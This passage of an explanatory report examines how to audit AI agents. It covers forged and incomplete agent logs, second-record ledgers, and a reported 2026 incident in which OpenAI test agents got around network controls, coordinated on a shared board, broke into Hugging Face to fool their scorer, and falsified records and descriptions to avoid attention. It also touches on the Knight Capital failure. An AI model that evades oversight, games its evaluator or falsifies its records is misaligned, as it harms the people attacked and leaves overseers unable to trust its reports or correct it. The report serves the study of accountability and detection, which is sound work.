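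Zhao and colleagues quote a draft from an IETF working group, which states that local confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The draft requires seven fields in every audit entry. These include the requested action but not details such as the recipient, so a company could log all seven and still have no record of who received the document. The researchers want each approval to cover the exact details of the action, and they want the gateway to check for a grant before it delivers anything.

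Like the signed approvals in the previous section, a grant doesn't show that the approval was sensible. And tx-23 might still have been a good email that the user intended to send. People asked to approve every action separately may approve them without reading, so the researchers prefer one approval for a defined batch.

### Why an omitted violation leaves a valid log

The proof relies on a simplified model of an audit, with these assumptions:

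- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes and may sign its own log. It can leave actions out but never logs one that didn't happen.
- Independent writers, such as the gateway and the authorization server, accurately record whatever passes through them. The audited party can't alter or forge their records.
- An approval under a signed-in account came from the account's owner.
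- A complete log contains every event of its kind for the period.
- A sound checking procedure never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

March could go one of two ways. In the first, the agent sends two emails, both with valid grants, and logs both. In the second, it sends and logs the same two emails, then sends a third without a grant and doesn't log it. The agent's log is byte-for-byte identical in both cases, and so are its fingerprints, signatures and any checkpoints the firm deposited elsewhere.

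An auditor who reads only this log has to reach the same verdict in both versions. Since "supported" would be wrong in the second version and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, the only sound verdict is "undecidable".

The same argument applies to any log that looks clean, because the agent could always have taken one more action that it didn't log. In the toy chain from the previous section, four refunds gave a final fingerprint of 91 and an epoch root of 87. If the agent had paid a fifth refund outside the log, both numbers would be the same. Stronger cryptography wouldn't help, since the missing refund never goes into the calculation.

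Refuting a claim is much easier. If the shop claims that its agent never pays more than £500 and the agent's log contains a £600 refund, the claim is false. Under these assumptions, the audited party's records can refute a claim of full compliance but can never support it. For P-7, the auditor also needs the authorization server's complete log, because the violation is a missing grant.

The assumption that the agent never invents entries is generous, but only the refutation depends on it. If the agent could invent entries too, a £600 refund in its log might never have happened. The auditor still could not reach "supported", because there would be even more possible histories to rule out.

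The gateway's log distinguishes the two versions of March because the third email appears in it. But if the agent can also open a web browser and send messages from a personal account, the auditor again faces a possible violation that would leave no mark in any record she reads. The proof also covers this case. If an unrecorded violation could have happened without changing the independent records, no sound procedure can return "supported".

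This also limits what a company can show with records it keeps entirely by itself. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes that organizations log approvals and waivers alongside technical events in their own pipelines. A bank could use such a trail to find out which version of its chatbot gave a customer bad advice and who approved that version. But if only the bank writes to the trail, an outsider still can't confirm that it is complete.

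The proof is short and easy to check. It is less certain that the method works well in practice, because Zhao and colleagues haven't tested it on real logs. The framework also leaves out sampling and materiality, which financial auditors use to decide how many records to examine and which errors are large enough to matter. One bad email in ten thousand contradicts the claim just as five thousand would. A firm that can tolerate a few failures would need to make a weaker claim, and Zhao and colleagues don't work out the verdicts for such a claim.

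### What agent frameworks record

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same problem on real agent software. The title refers to the courtroom rule that a party's statements about its own conduct don't prove what it did.

They began by searching sixteen agent frameworks with public source code, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. They found none. Three frameworks kept a log that the software only added to, and one of those also computed a checksum over it. The other thirteen kept no such log. A language model read the code and had to cite a file and line for each verdict. A model from a second company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and also found no framework that qualified. No person rechecked these verdicts. On other parts of the audit, human judges agreed with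 the model on 26 of 33 items, just under the 80% the researchers had required, so they base no claims on those parts.

Next they added a hash chain to aider, a coding assistant, and made it write false records. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a sentence the model had never written, claiming that it had rerun the whole test suite and that every test passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 records. The proof by Zhao and colleagues predicts the result of the first 14 runs, and the other 14 show that harnesses can also invent entries.

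Some records were incomplete even though nobody had tampered with them. The coding agent SWE-agent accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but it saves neither the reply nor its own rejection. It does the same when a call contains an argument it doesn't accept. In 28 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made 412 tool calls, and 37 of them were missing from the saved records. The gaps affected 19 of the runs, but every record looked complete.

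SWE-agent had refused these calls, so most of the missing records were of actions the agent only attempted. Such attempts can still matter a great deal to an auditor. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that tries to send an email, fails a policy check, rewrites the message and gets approval on the second attempt. If the log contains only the second attempt, the auditor can't tell whether this was an ordinary email or a way around the policy.

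Dai and colleagues examined 365 unaltered records of ordinary coding tasks from several harnesses and found that 33, about one in eleven, would mislead a reader. Nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent.

### Whether a careful reader notices

To test whether an experienced investigator could spot a false record by reading it closely, Dai and colleagues had agents attempt fourteen software repair tasks. Eight were based on real production failures, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a public set of coding problems. The researchers ran each task twice in each of five harnesses with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 choosing the actions, then twice more with DeepSeek V4 Pro. They repeated the tasks in three of the harnesses with GPT-5.5. Each run lasted at most seven minutes.

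Three models then read records from the Claude runs and tried to identify the fault that the agent had worked on. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 91% of runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 81% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in 74%. When given only the final code, none succeeded in more than 17%.

The models were much worse at judging their own evidence. They had to quote the passages that supported their answers and say whether each was corroborated, meaning it rested on something other than the agent's own words. Gemini described 96% of its quotations as corroborated, but a mechanical check found that 41% were. The corresponding figures were 94% and 48% for DeepSeek, and 87% and 69% for Claude. The check was lenient, because it counted tool output as corroboration even when the harness itself had filed that output.

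For the main test, the researchers made one change to each of 115 records. They removed a message, changed one (for example, by turning a failed test into a passed one) or added a fake one. They then mixed the altered records with the 115 originals and asked readers whether each record had been altered. Twenty human volunteers also took part. Three of them judged each record, and the majority decided.

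| Reader | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| Panels of three people | 37% | 10% |

Gemini detected 85% of the alterations but also flagged two in five clean records, so an auditor who relied on it would have to investigate many false alarms. Claude was the most useful of the four models, although it missed half the alterations.

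Before the test, the researchers revised their forgery method five times, until Claude could no longer reliably pick out the altered copy when comparing the two versions side by side. Readers would presumably catch clumsier changes more often, but a person with something to hide has good reason to be careful and can practise against the same models.

Readers did better with some of aider's false records. When the researchers asked directly whether each record was a faithful account, Claude flagged all 14 that contained the invented sentence, probably because they had no test output to support it. Claude couldn't tell the 14 records with a missing reply from honest ones, since a missing message may leave nothing in the record to raise suspicion.

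### A second writer for the same events

Dai and colleagues tested a remedy, which was to keep a second record from outside the harness. Any harness has to call the model and act on the computer it runs on, so they recorded both. One program logged every request to the model and every reply, and another logged every process that started and every file that changed. Together these records form a ledger that the harness can't write to.

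A script then compares the ledger with the harness's own record to find messages the harness left out, which appear only in the ledger, and messages it invented or changed, which appear only in the record. The script found no model reply in the ledger containing the sentence that aider invented.

The comparison is complicated because harnesses legitimately add their own text, such as error messages. The researchers had to write rules for splitting each record format into messages and a list of harmless additions to ignore. Anyone who writes such rules after seeing the data can tailor them to make the results look good, so it matters a lot when the researchers fixed theirs.

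| Records | Alterations found | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude runs, with the original at hand for comparison | 98 of 115 | Not measured |
| DeepSeek runs, each record read by itself | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 after further exemptions |
| GPT-5.5 runs, with every rule fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses with GPT-5.5, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

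The third row, which covers the GPT-5.5 runs, is the strongest evidence because the researchers committed the rules to the project's repository before the first run. In the second row, they added some exemptions after reading the records, so its count of one false alarm is hard to trust. The zeros in the last column refer to the check for invented and changed messages. The check for omissions flagged 15 of the 84 clean records, and in each case SWE-agent had dropped tool calls.

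A check that never raises an alarm would also flag no clean records. To rule this out, the researchers compared 199 clean records with the ledger from a different task, and the script flagged all 199.

The 52 in the last row depends on a correction. One harness, opencode, stores its record in a database, and the researchers' preregistered scoring script couldn't read the exported text properly. It found three of eight omissions, then all eight after the researchers decoded the export. With the original script, the total would have been 47 of 56, and the paper reports that prediction as a failure.

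The benefit came from the mechanical comparison. Simply giving the reader models the ledger along with the record did not make them better at identifying the fault in the Claude runs. They mostly quoted the agent's own words from the ledger, which proves that the agent produced those words but not that they were true.

Another experiment showed why the ledger needs both halves. The researchers intercepted the output of a failing software test and changed it to a pass before it reached the model or the record. The log of model traffic therefore contained the same false result and matched the record. But the program watching the computer had logged the test's exit code, the number a program returns to indicate success or failure. This exposed the false result in all 11 runs where it occurred and raised no alarms in 14 ordinary runs.

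### What gets past the second writer

The two alterations missed in the GPT-5.5 runs were a removed message and a change from "failed" to "passed" in a run's last test output. The harness never sends its final tool output back to the model, so the log of model traffic didn't contain that output, even though the last test result is often the most important one. The exit code can reveal a false pass, but it doesn't preserve the rest of the output.

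The researchers also gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to insert 100 false messages into records without being caught, in two rounds of 50. The check caught all 65 messages that the model wrote from scratch but missed all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the same record, because it tests only whether the ledger contains those words. After the first round, the researchers wrote a stricter version, which caught all 50 attempts in the second round. It also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from cline, one of the harnesses, while the original check had flagged none of them.

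More basically, the second writer can't record actions that bypass it. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers closed off the network so that the harness could connect to the outside only through their logging program, and no other connection succeeded. This was practical for coding tasks that don't need the internet. An office agent with email, a browser and a payment account has many more routes out, and somebody has to find and cover each one. Isolation can also change the behaviour under test. When the researchers repeated the aider test in a closed network, the harness couldn't download a file describing the model's limits. It fell back to a much shorter maximum reply, seven runs ended after a single call, and the researchers had to restart the test.

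Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) address part of this problem in *HANSARD*, a design they haven't yet tested. Independent witnesses at five points, including tool calls and messages between agents, would number the entries at each point. If somebody deleted entry 17, the jump from 16 to 18 would reveal the deletion. The numbering wouldn't detect an action that avoids all five points, so before the agent starts work, the company would have to publish a list of the unwatched routes it knows about. An investigator could then tell whether evidence had disappeared or the company had never planned to keep it.

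Zhao and colleagues recommend naming a second writer for every class of consequential action and comparing the records routinely, which would catch a dropped entry within days instead of after a dispute. For the refund shop, the bank is the second writer for refunds. For vouchers, the shop could use the tills where customers spend them, though the tills would have no record of a voucher until someone spent it.

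It also matters who runs the second writer. Dai and colleagues assume that the harness may falsify its log but that the operator is honest. In many audits, the operator is the party under suspicion. An operator that controls both the harness and the ledger can falsify both, so comparing them proves very little. To address this, the researchers turn to the copy of each call kept by the company that supplies the model. They retrieved copies of all 708 calls from the main GPT-5.5 runs, and every one matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned copies of only about three quarters of the calls. These copies contain what passed between the harness and the model, so they can't confirm that a payment went through or that an email arrived. They also aren't independent if the model provider is the company under audit.

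The experiment also did not test agents that work for weeks, share a memory or hand tasks to one another. It shows that a second record can make short coding runs checkable, which is an improvement on a hash chain that verified all 28 false records. An auditor of a bank's agents would need to repeat the experiment on the bank's own systems.

### The privacy cost of a second record

The technical overhead is small. The logging program added about a millisecond per call. The ledger needs to hold only 8% more data than the original record, although the researchers' version took up nearly three times as much space because it stored many intermediate copies.

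Privacy is a harder problem because most of that ledger is a second copy of the agent's record. If the shop kept one and a customer explained that she had missed the 30-day window because she was in hospital, her message would be stored in both the harness's record and the ledger. The model provider might hold a third copy. More staff could read the message, and a request to delete it would have to reach every place that stored it. Dai and colleagues used synthetic data and public code, so they didn't face this problem. Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a constraint on how people collect and keep evidence. Zhao and colleagues leave it out of their analysis but recommend that the second writer keep only the fields the verdict requires, with limits on access and storage time.

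Some claims can be checked with a very small second record. For P-7, the gateway only needs to record the recipient, the attachment's fingerprint, the time and the program that sent the email. With those four fields and the grant log, an auditor can catch tx-23 without opening the document, so a firm that wants to prove who approved its emails can keep a sparse record. The same fields would not reveal the sentence that aider's harness invented, because that check has to compare the actual words. A firm that wants to prove what its agent told a customer will therefore have to store the conversation twice.

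## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026: investigating from imperfect records

Dai and colleagues knew what had really happened because they altered the records themselves, but investigators of a real incident have no known answer to check their findings against. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, and most of the activity came from an internal research model comparable in scale to the public model GPT-5.6 Sol.

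OpenAI asked three outside researchers to work out what the agents had done and why. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes the state of the evidence in almost as much detail as the attack.

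### Six days on site

The agents' tasks came from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must attack a piece of test software through one specified weakness and bring back a string of text, the flag, as proof. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be attacked in the specified way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Many of those with impossible tasks discovered they could leave messages for one another in an internal software store they all used.

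The incident left two kinds of record. Each transcript contains one agent's actions and written reasoning, and the message board, which OpenAI copied on 20 July, contains what the agents told each other. Every message on the board should match an action in some agent's transcript, so the investigators could use one record to look for gaps in the other.

| Visit | Records available | State of the evidence |
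|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts and 150,000 board entries, later about 285 transcripts and all 1.2 million entries | Too little time with the fuller data for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 transcripts and 1.2 million entries | The transcripts covered only a minority of the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts in total | Close to complete for the period in scope |

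OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face. The transcripts alone did not show how much this search had missed, so the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the author of only three of those in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and put the share at roughly 30%.

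The final set came mainly from a simpler rule that included every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that posted them, and probably another six to the right agent. They conclude that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of activity on the board. With one miss in 100, the true miss rate could be nearly 5%, so the sample supports "about 95% or more", and any further confidence has to come from the breadth of the search rule.

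### Numbers, sequence and motive

According to the investigators, roughly 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. The first two figures come mostly from counting, although software first had to reassemble some 6,000 files that the agents had posted in about a million fragments. The third is less certain because it depends on the judgment of GPT-5.6 Sol, which read the transcripts and decided which agents had attacked Hugging Face or done work that clearly served the attack.

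The order of events is fairly well established at the scale of hours. The main board appeared late on 8 July. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate flags without solving their tasks. They reached private Hugging Face data early on 11 July and gained much deeper access that afternoon. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in.

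At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the analysis had rated as the attack's main coordinators. OpenAI found out that its agents were responsible only on 20 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The most effective interruption of the attack may therefore have been an accident, although in an ordinary log it would look like corrective action by staff. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed the agents, but say they don't know why.

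The agents looked to Hugging Face for details of the scorer, the program that would mark their work, so that they could fool it. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained a flag in the wrong way. They were probably not trying to steal the test answers, because they could already produce the flags two days earlier.

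An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour supports the same conclusion. It tagged 97 of them as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as wanting task solutions or other agents' transcripts, with some agents getting both tags. When limited to one main motive per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these tags closely, so the order of events is better evidence than the tags.

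The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they obtained their flags. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, and they could have passed by simply submitting the flags. Even someone who knew exactly how the test worked and had a perfect list of every command would have struggled to explain why the agents went to so much trouble. The explanation depends on their false belief, and the only direct evidence of that belief is what they wrote.

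### Times, gaps and unreliable readers

The transcripts gave an approximate start and end for each agent but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct those times with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent saw the time, for instance by asking its computer for the date. If an agent saw 14:00 and then, ten steps later, 14:30, they would estimate that the fourth step happened at 14:12.

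To test this, they hid about 139,000 known times, one by one, and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of estimates fell within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covered stretches where estimating was easy. OpenAI also looked up the true times of 20 actions, and in that small sample the estimates were accurate to within a few minutes. The estimates are precise enough to establish that the agents could generate flags well before the attack, but not which of two agents had an idea first if they were a minute apart.

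Most transcripts also lack a small part of the agent's activity. When an agent's working environment crashed and restarted, the record of its latest actions could disappear along with its memory of them. One agent saw messages that it had evidently posted and wrote that it didn't remember sending them. Other transcripts appear to stop early. The investigators believe they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The missing part includes the ends of some runs, when agents would have handed in their work, so it isn't a random sample. The loss of those endings is one reason the report can't say which forms of cheating the agents finally used.

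Agents had also falsified some tool records in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set. Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test, but they couldn't rule out subtler cases.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in credits that OpenAI supplied. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues did not notice the model lying to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

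They argue that people could not have read this much material in the time available, which seems right. Many statements about what "the agents" thought are therefore one model's summary of another model's words, with people checking a sample.

### Whose word the inquiry relied on

OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction. They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, so they could ask for more data but couldn't search for it themselves. They saw only one transcript from the period between 26 June and 6 July, and relied on OpenAI's statement that nothing critical to the incident was missing from that period.

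*Agent Flight Recorder* took its name from aviation. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out that an aircraft's recorder is trustworthy because its manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator opens it, whereas an operator's own log is more like a logbook that the crew writes. The paper proposes adding a measurement from secure hardware that outsiders can use to confirm which software wrote the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues, who have the same kind of hardware in mind for their recorder, note that a stolen hardware key could still defeat it.

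In this case, such a measurement could show that genuine recording software had produced a transcript, but not that OpenAI had handed over every transcript. Checkpoints deposited outside OpenAI during the tests would have helped more with that. The copy of the message board needed such checkpoints too, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, and by 19 July agents had administrator rights over machines that ran the store. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the board, but can't rule it out.

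Hugging Face provided a second source for a few facts. Its account of when it shut the agents out on 13 July matches the transcripts.

The terms of access drew criticism as well. OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered and could remove any non-public information from the report. It limited quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, so the investigators paraphrased the rest. The agreement covered seven questions, mostly about the agents' conduct. It left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs.

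A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* was posted, argued that nobody should regard it as "a truly independent report". The commenter wrote that METR and Redwood depend on OpenAI's goodwill for free computing and access to future incidents, while OpenAI gets good publicity without real scrutiny. The commenter praised the investigators' work and blamed the company for the restrictions.

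The report partly concedes the point about incentives. The investigators write that they knew a hostile report might discourage other companies from letting outsiders in, and that this affected judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive claims. They took no payment apart from the credits, and they state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions without the report saying so. OpenAI said it did not supply a fuller dataset in early August because assembling one would take substantial extra time. It then supplied most of what they had asked for within two weeks and invited them back to use it.

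The criticism is stronger when applied to the inquiry's scope than to its findings. An inquiry controlled by OpenAI would probably not have reported that its first dataset contained only a minority of the activity, or that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had worked together. But the restrictions kept outsiders from investigating the questions on which OpenAI had the most to lose. METR had called for broader access before it agreed to OpenAI's terms on 29 July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR proposed that independent researchers should lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, with the power to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

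### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI's response was outside the investigators' remit, but their report and the press coverage contain enough dates to follow it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June | An agent gains administrator access to the software store and finds other agents' messages there |
| 27 June | A security monitoring tool alerts OpenAI |
| 4–5 July | Heavy traffic from agents causes an outage, and a security investigation begins |
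| 6 July | OpenAI switches to a fresh copy of the store, which erases the messages |
| 7 July | OpenAI approves a restart of the experiments |
| 8 July | Agents are exchanging messages again by 17:00 UTC |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19–20 July | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents did it |

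Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which reported the June alert, says OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. According to Forlini, OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

The corrective switch on 6 July did not stop agents from leaving messages, although a log of it would show a thorough response. OpenAI had found a weakness that gave agents administrator access, worked on closing it, replaced the affected system and approved the restart. But agents could still leave messages with the ordinary permissions they needed to install software, and they were doing so within about a day of the restart.

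Whether the restart was reasonable depends on what the staff knew when they approved it. The transcript from 26 June already contained evidence that agents were cooperating, since it shows an agent discovering a bulletin board and describing what the others were using it for. If anyone had read that transcript by 6 July, restarting with the same shared store would be hard to defend. If nobody had, the mistake was made earlier, when records were collected on this scale without a way to read them in time. It is unclear from the published record whether anyone had read it. The replacement also destroyed the earlier messages, which were some of the evidence needed to judge the decision.

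The contact on 17 July fits the second explanation. OpenAI approached Hugging Face as a possible victim while its own systems contained tens of thousands of messages about the attack. In its technical report, OpenAI (2026) maintains that its guardrails for public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. The agents under test were running with reduced safeguards, so a system capable of detecting the attack from the records may have existed but not been connected to them. In October, METR called on companies to treat the tools that record and monitor agents as security-critical infrastructure.

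### Written reasoning as evidence of motive

Almost everything known about the agents' motives comes from their chains of thought, the text a model writes while working out what to do. Specialists disagree about whether an audit trail should include this text. Some guidance for agent developers recommends logging it, including the plans an agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out of their recorder, partly for privacy. OpenAI also raised a commercial concern, citing intellectual property when it limited quotations from the agents' chains of thought.

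A small episode shows what a log without reasoning would lose. One agent found that it could send email from a machine the agents had taken over, and asked the board whether it should write to a researcher for access to a dataset. Another agent vetoed the idea, and the first complied. A log of actions alone would show a request, a denial and compliance, which could look like a routine rule check. The reasoning shows that the second agent objected because the email would manipulate a real person. The objection was sound, but the agent that made it was probably involved in the break-in itself, and the wider attack went ahead.

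An agent's recorded reasoning can also show whether it broke a rule knowingly or by mistake. A list of commands would look the same in either case. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," meaning Hugging Face's systems. The investigators searched samples of transcripts and found many similar remarks, and no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was part of its task. Another agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but said it was continuing because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

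All of this assumes that the model acted for the reasons it wrote down. A model could write down a different reason or omit the real one. The incident provides some evidence for and against this assumption.

Some evidence suggests that the agents' written reasons can be trusted. The agents wrote very frankly about cheating, and a search of the whole set found none shaping their reasoning to fool the scorer. They seem to have assumed that the scorer wouldn't read their reasoning, perhaps because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought. Their words also matched their actions when those actions put them at risk. One agent with little of its budget left agreed to try something that might crash it permanently, so that the others could learn from the result. It announced the attempt, and its transcript ends right after that.

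The evidence on concealment is less reassuring. Some agents attached bland, false descriptions to the malicious material they submitted to Hugging Face, apparently to avoid attention. Searches for agents reasoning about hiding from people found only rare and weak examples, so an auditor who searched only the reasoning would have underestimated how much the agents hid. The agents may never have written down their purpose, or the AI reader, GPT-5.6 Sol, may have missed it. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and its account of one of these submissions did not make clear that the agent had been deceptive.

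A stronger test would remove the supposed reason for the attacks by rerunning the agents with a truthful note that nothing would check how they obtained their flags. If the attacks stopped, fear of the scorer was a real cause, and if they continued, the written explanation was incomplete. Wijk and colleagues couldn't try this on the model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The motives in the report are therefore the ones the agents gave, checked against the order of events but not by experiment.

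Outside readers have less evidence to work with. The review *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticizes OpenAI's own report for including essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models, so these readers have to rely on the thirty quotations and the paraphrases in the investigators' report.

OpenAI plans to rely more on this kind of evidence, and its technical report lists wider monitoring of chains of thought among the remedies. That would probably have caught agents that reasoned as openly as these did. But they may have been open because they believed nobody who mattered was reading. They worked hard to manipulate the records they thought the scorer would check, and a later model that learns its reasoning is checked too would have the same incentive to control what it writes there.

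## Knight Capital, 2012: a recorded correction that made the fault worse

Investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to infer the agents' motives from what the agents wrote. The trading failure at Knight Capital on 1 August 2012 is easier to examine because the software followed fixed rules, used no AI in the modern sense, and left the correction to people. Knight's order router was sending large numbers of unwanted orders to the market. Staff responded by removing the newest code from the servers where it was working correctly, which increased the number of unwanted orders.

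Knight was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The main public account of the failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from Knight's regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The order settled the charges without Knight admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them.

### One server out of eight

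Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A feature called Power Peg had once done this job, with a counter that stopped it when the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg.

Suppose a customer wanted 1,000 shares and the router bought them 100 at a time. With a working counter, Power Peg would have stopped after the tenth purchase. After 2005, it would have kept buying until somebody intervened.

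In July 2012 Knight was preparing new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace the old Power Peg feature, and it reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg, a yes-or-no marker on each order. From 27 July Knight installed the code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked his work, and no written procedure required a check.

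### The 45 minutes

At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began emailing a group of staff messages that named the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

After the market opened, Power Peg processed 212 customer orders. In about 45 minutes, the router sent millions of smaller orders, which produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks. In its press release, the SEC (2013) described these as "more than 4 million orders", but the settlement applies the figure to completed trades. Knight traded more than 397 million shares and was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted stock in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of stock it didn't own in the other 74. It eventually lost over $460 million.

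Senior staff saw large positions building up in one account as the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the large ones had come from. The technology team searched for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market.

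During that search, staff uninstalled the new code from the seven servers that had it.

| Servers | Effect of a flagged order before the removal | Effect of a flagged order after the removal |
|---|---|---|
| The seven with the new code | The router handled it correctly | Power Peg ran without a working counter |
| The eighth | Power Peg ran without a working counter | Power Peg ran without a working counter |

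The removal restored the old software, but customers' orders still arrived with the flag set. The old version had presumably seemed safe for years because no live order had carried that flag.

According to the SEC, removing the code "worsened the problem". Its account doesn't say who removed the code, exactly when or why, and doesn't estimate how much of the loss came afterward.

### What an exact log of the removal would prove

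Suppose Knight had kept a tamper-evident log with outside checkpoints, and a hypothetical entry in it recorded that a named engineer uninstalled the new release from servers one to seven at 9:48:12, with the approval of the head of operations. An auditor could confirm that nobody had changed the entry since the last checkpoint, and could check in a staff file that the head of operations had the authority to approve it. She could also compare the log with the exchanges' own trade records and see that unwanted trading rose after 9:48.

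She could not check whether the removal followed policy, because Knight had no written procedures for deploying code on this router or for guiding staff through a serious incident.

She also could not tell from the entry whether removing the code was a sensible response. To judge that, she would need a standard and an account of what staff knew at 9:48, what alternatives they had, and the likely consequences of each.

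Whether removing the new code was a mistake could depend on the standard used to judge it. John Allspaw, an engineer who studies how organizations handle failures, suggests in Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013) that going back to the last working version is an unsurprising response when new code misbehaves. By that standard, the removal was ordinary practice. The SEC took the view that a firm with direct market access needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, which favours stopping the router before looking for the cause. Knight had never given its staff such guidance, so it is fairer to hold the firm to this standard than the engineer who removed the code.

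Staff could see positions growing quickly and presumably knew that new code had just gone into use, so the new code was a natural suspect. Nobody had realized during the deployment that the eighth server still ran the old code, and the settlement doesn't record when anyone found out. The 97 emails pointed towards Power Peg, but staff did not use them to diagnose the problem. A log could prove that every email was delivered without showing that the people making the decision had read any of them. The auditor would have to decide whether to judge staff on what they knew or on what they could have found out in the time they had. It would also matter whether anyone who knew about the reused flag took part in the discussion.

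Staff could have disconnected the whole router without diagnosing the fault. They would have needed to know which server was failing and why before they could shut down the eighth server, copy the new code onto it or refuse flagged orders.

The consequences of disconnecting are harder to estimate. The router handled 1% or more of American share trading, so customers' orders would have gone unfilled or needed another route, and Knight would have lost business. Reverting the code would have cost almost nothing if the new code had been the cause. Knight's loss averaged about $10 million a minute over 45 minutes. Suppose that reverting the code would have stopped the loss at once if it worked, but that the loss would have continued for another 20 minutes, adding $200 million, if it didn't. If staff were 80% sure of their diagnosis, the expected loss from reverting first was 0.2 × $200 million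 = $40 million, and disconnecting was the better choice if it cost less than that. If they were 98% sure, the threshold falls to $4 million. These numbers only illustrate the reasoning, because staff didn't know the loss rate at the time and the final loss also depended on later prices.

On the published facts, removing the new code looks like a poor first step, though the guess behind it seems reasonable, because disconnecting the system would have limited the damage whatever the cause was. That judgment could change if staff had strong evidence that the new code was at fault, or if they couldn't yet see how large the positions were.

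### Hindsight in reviewers

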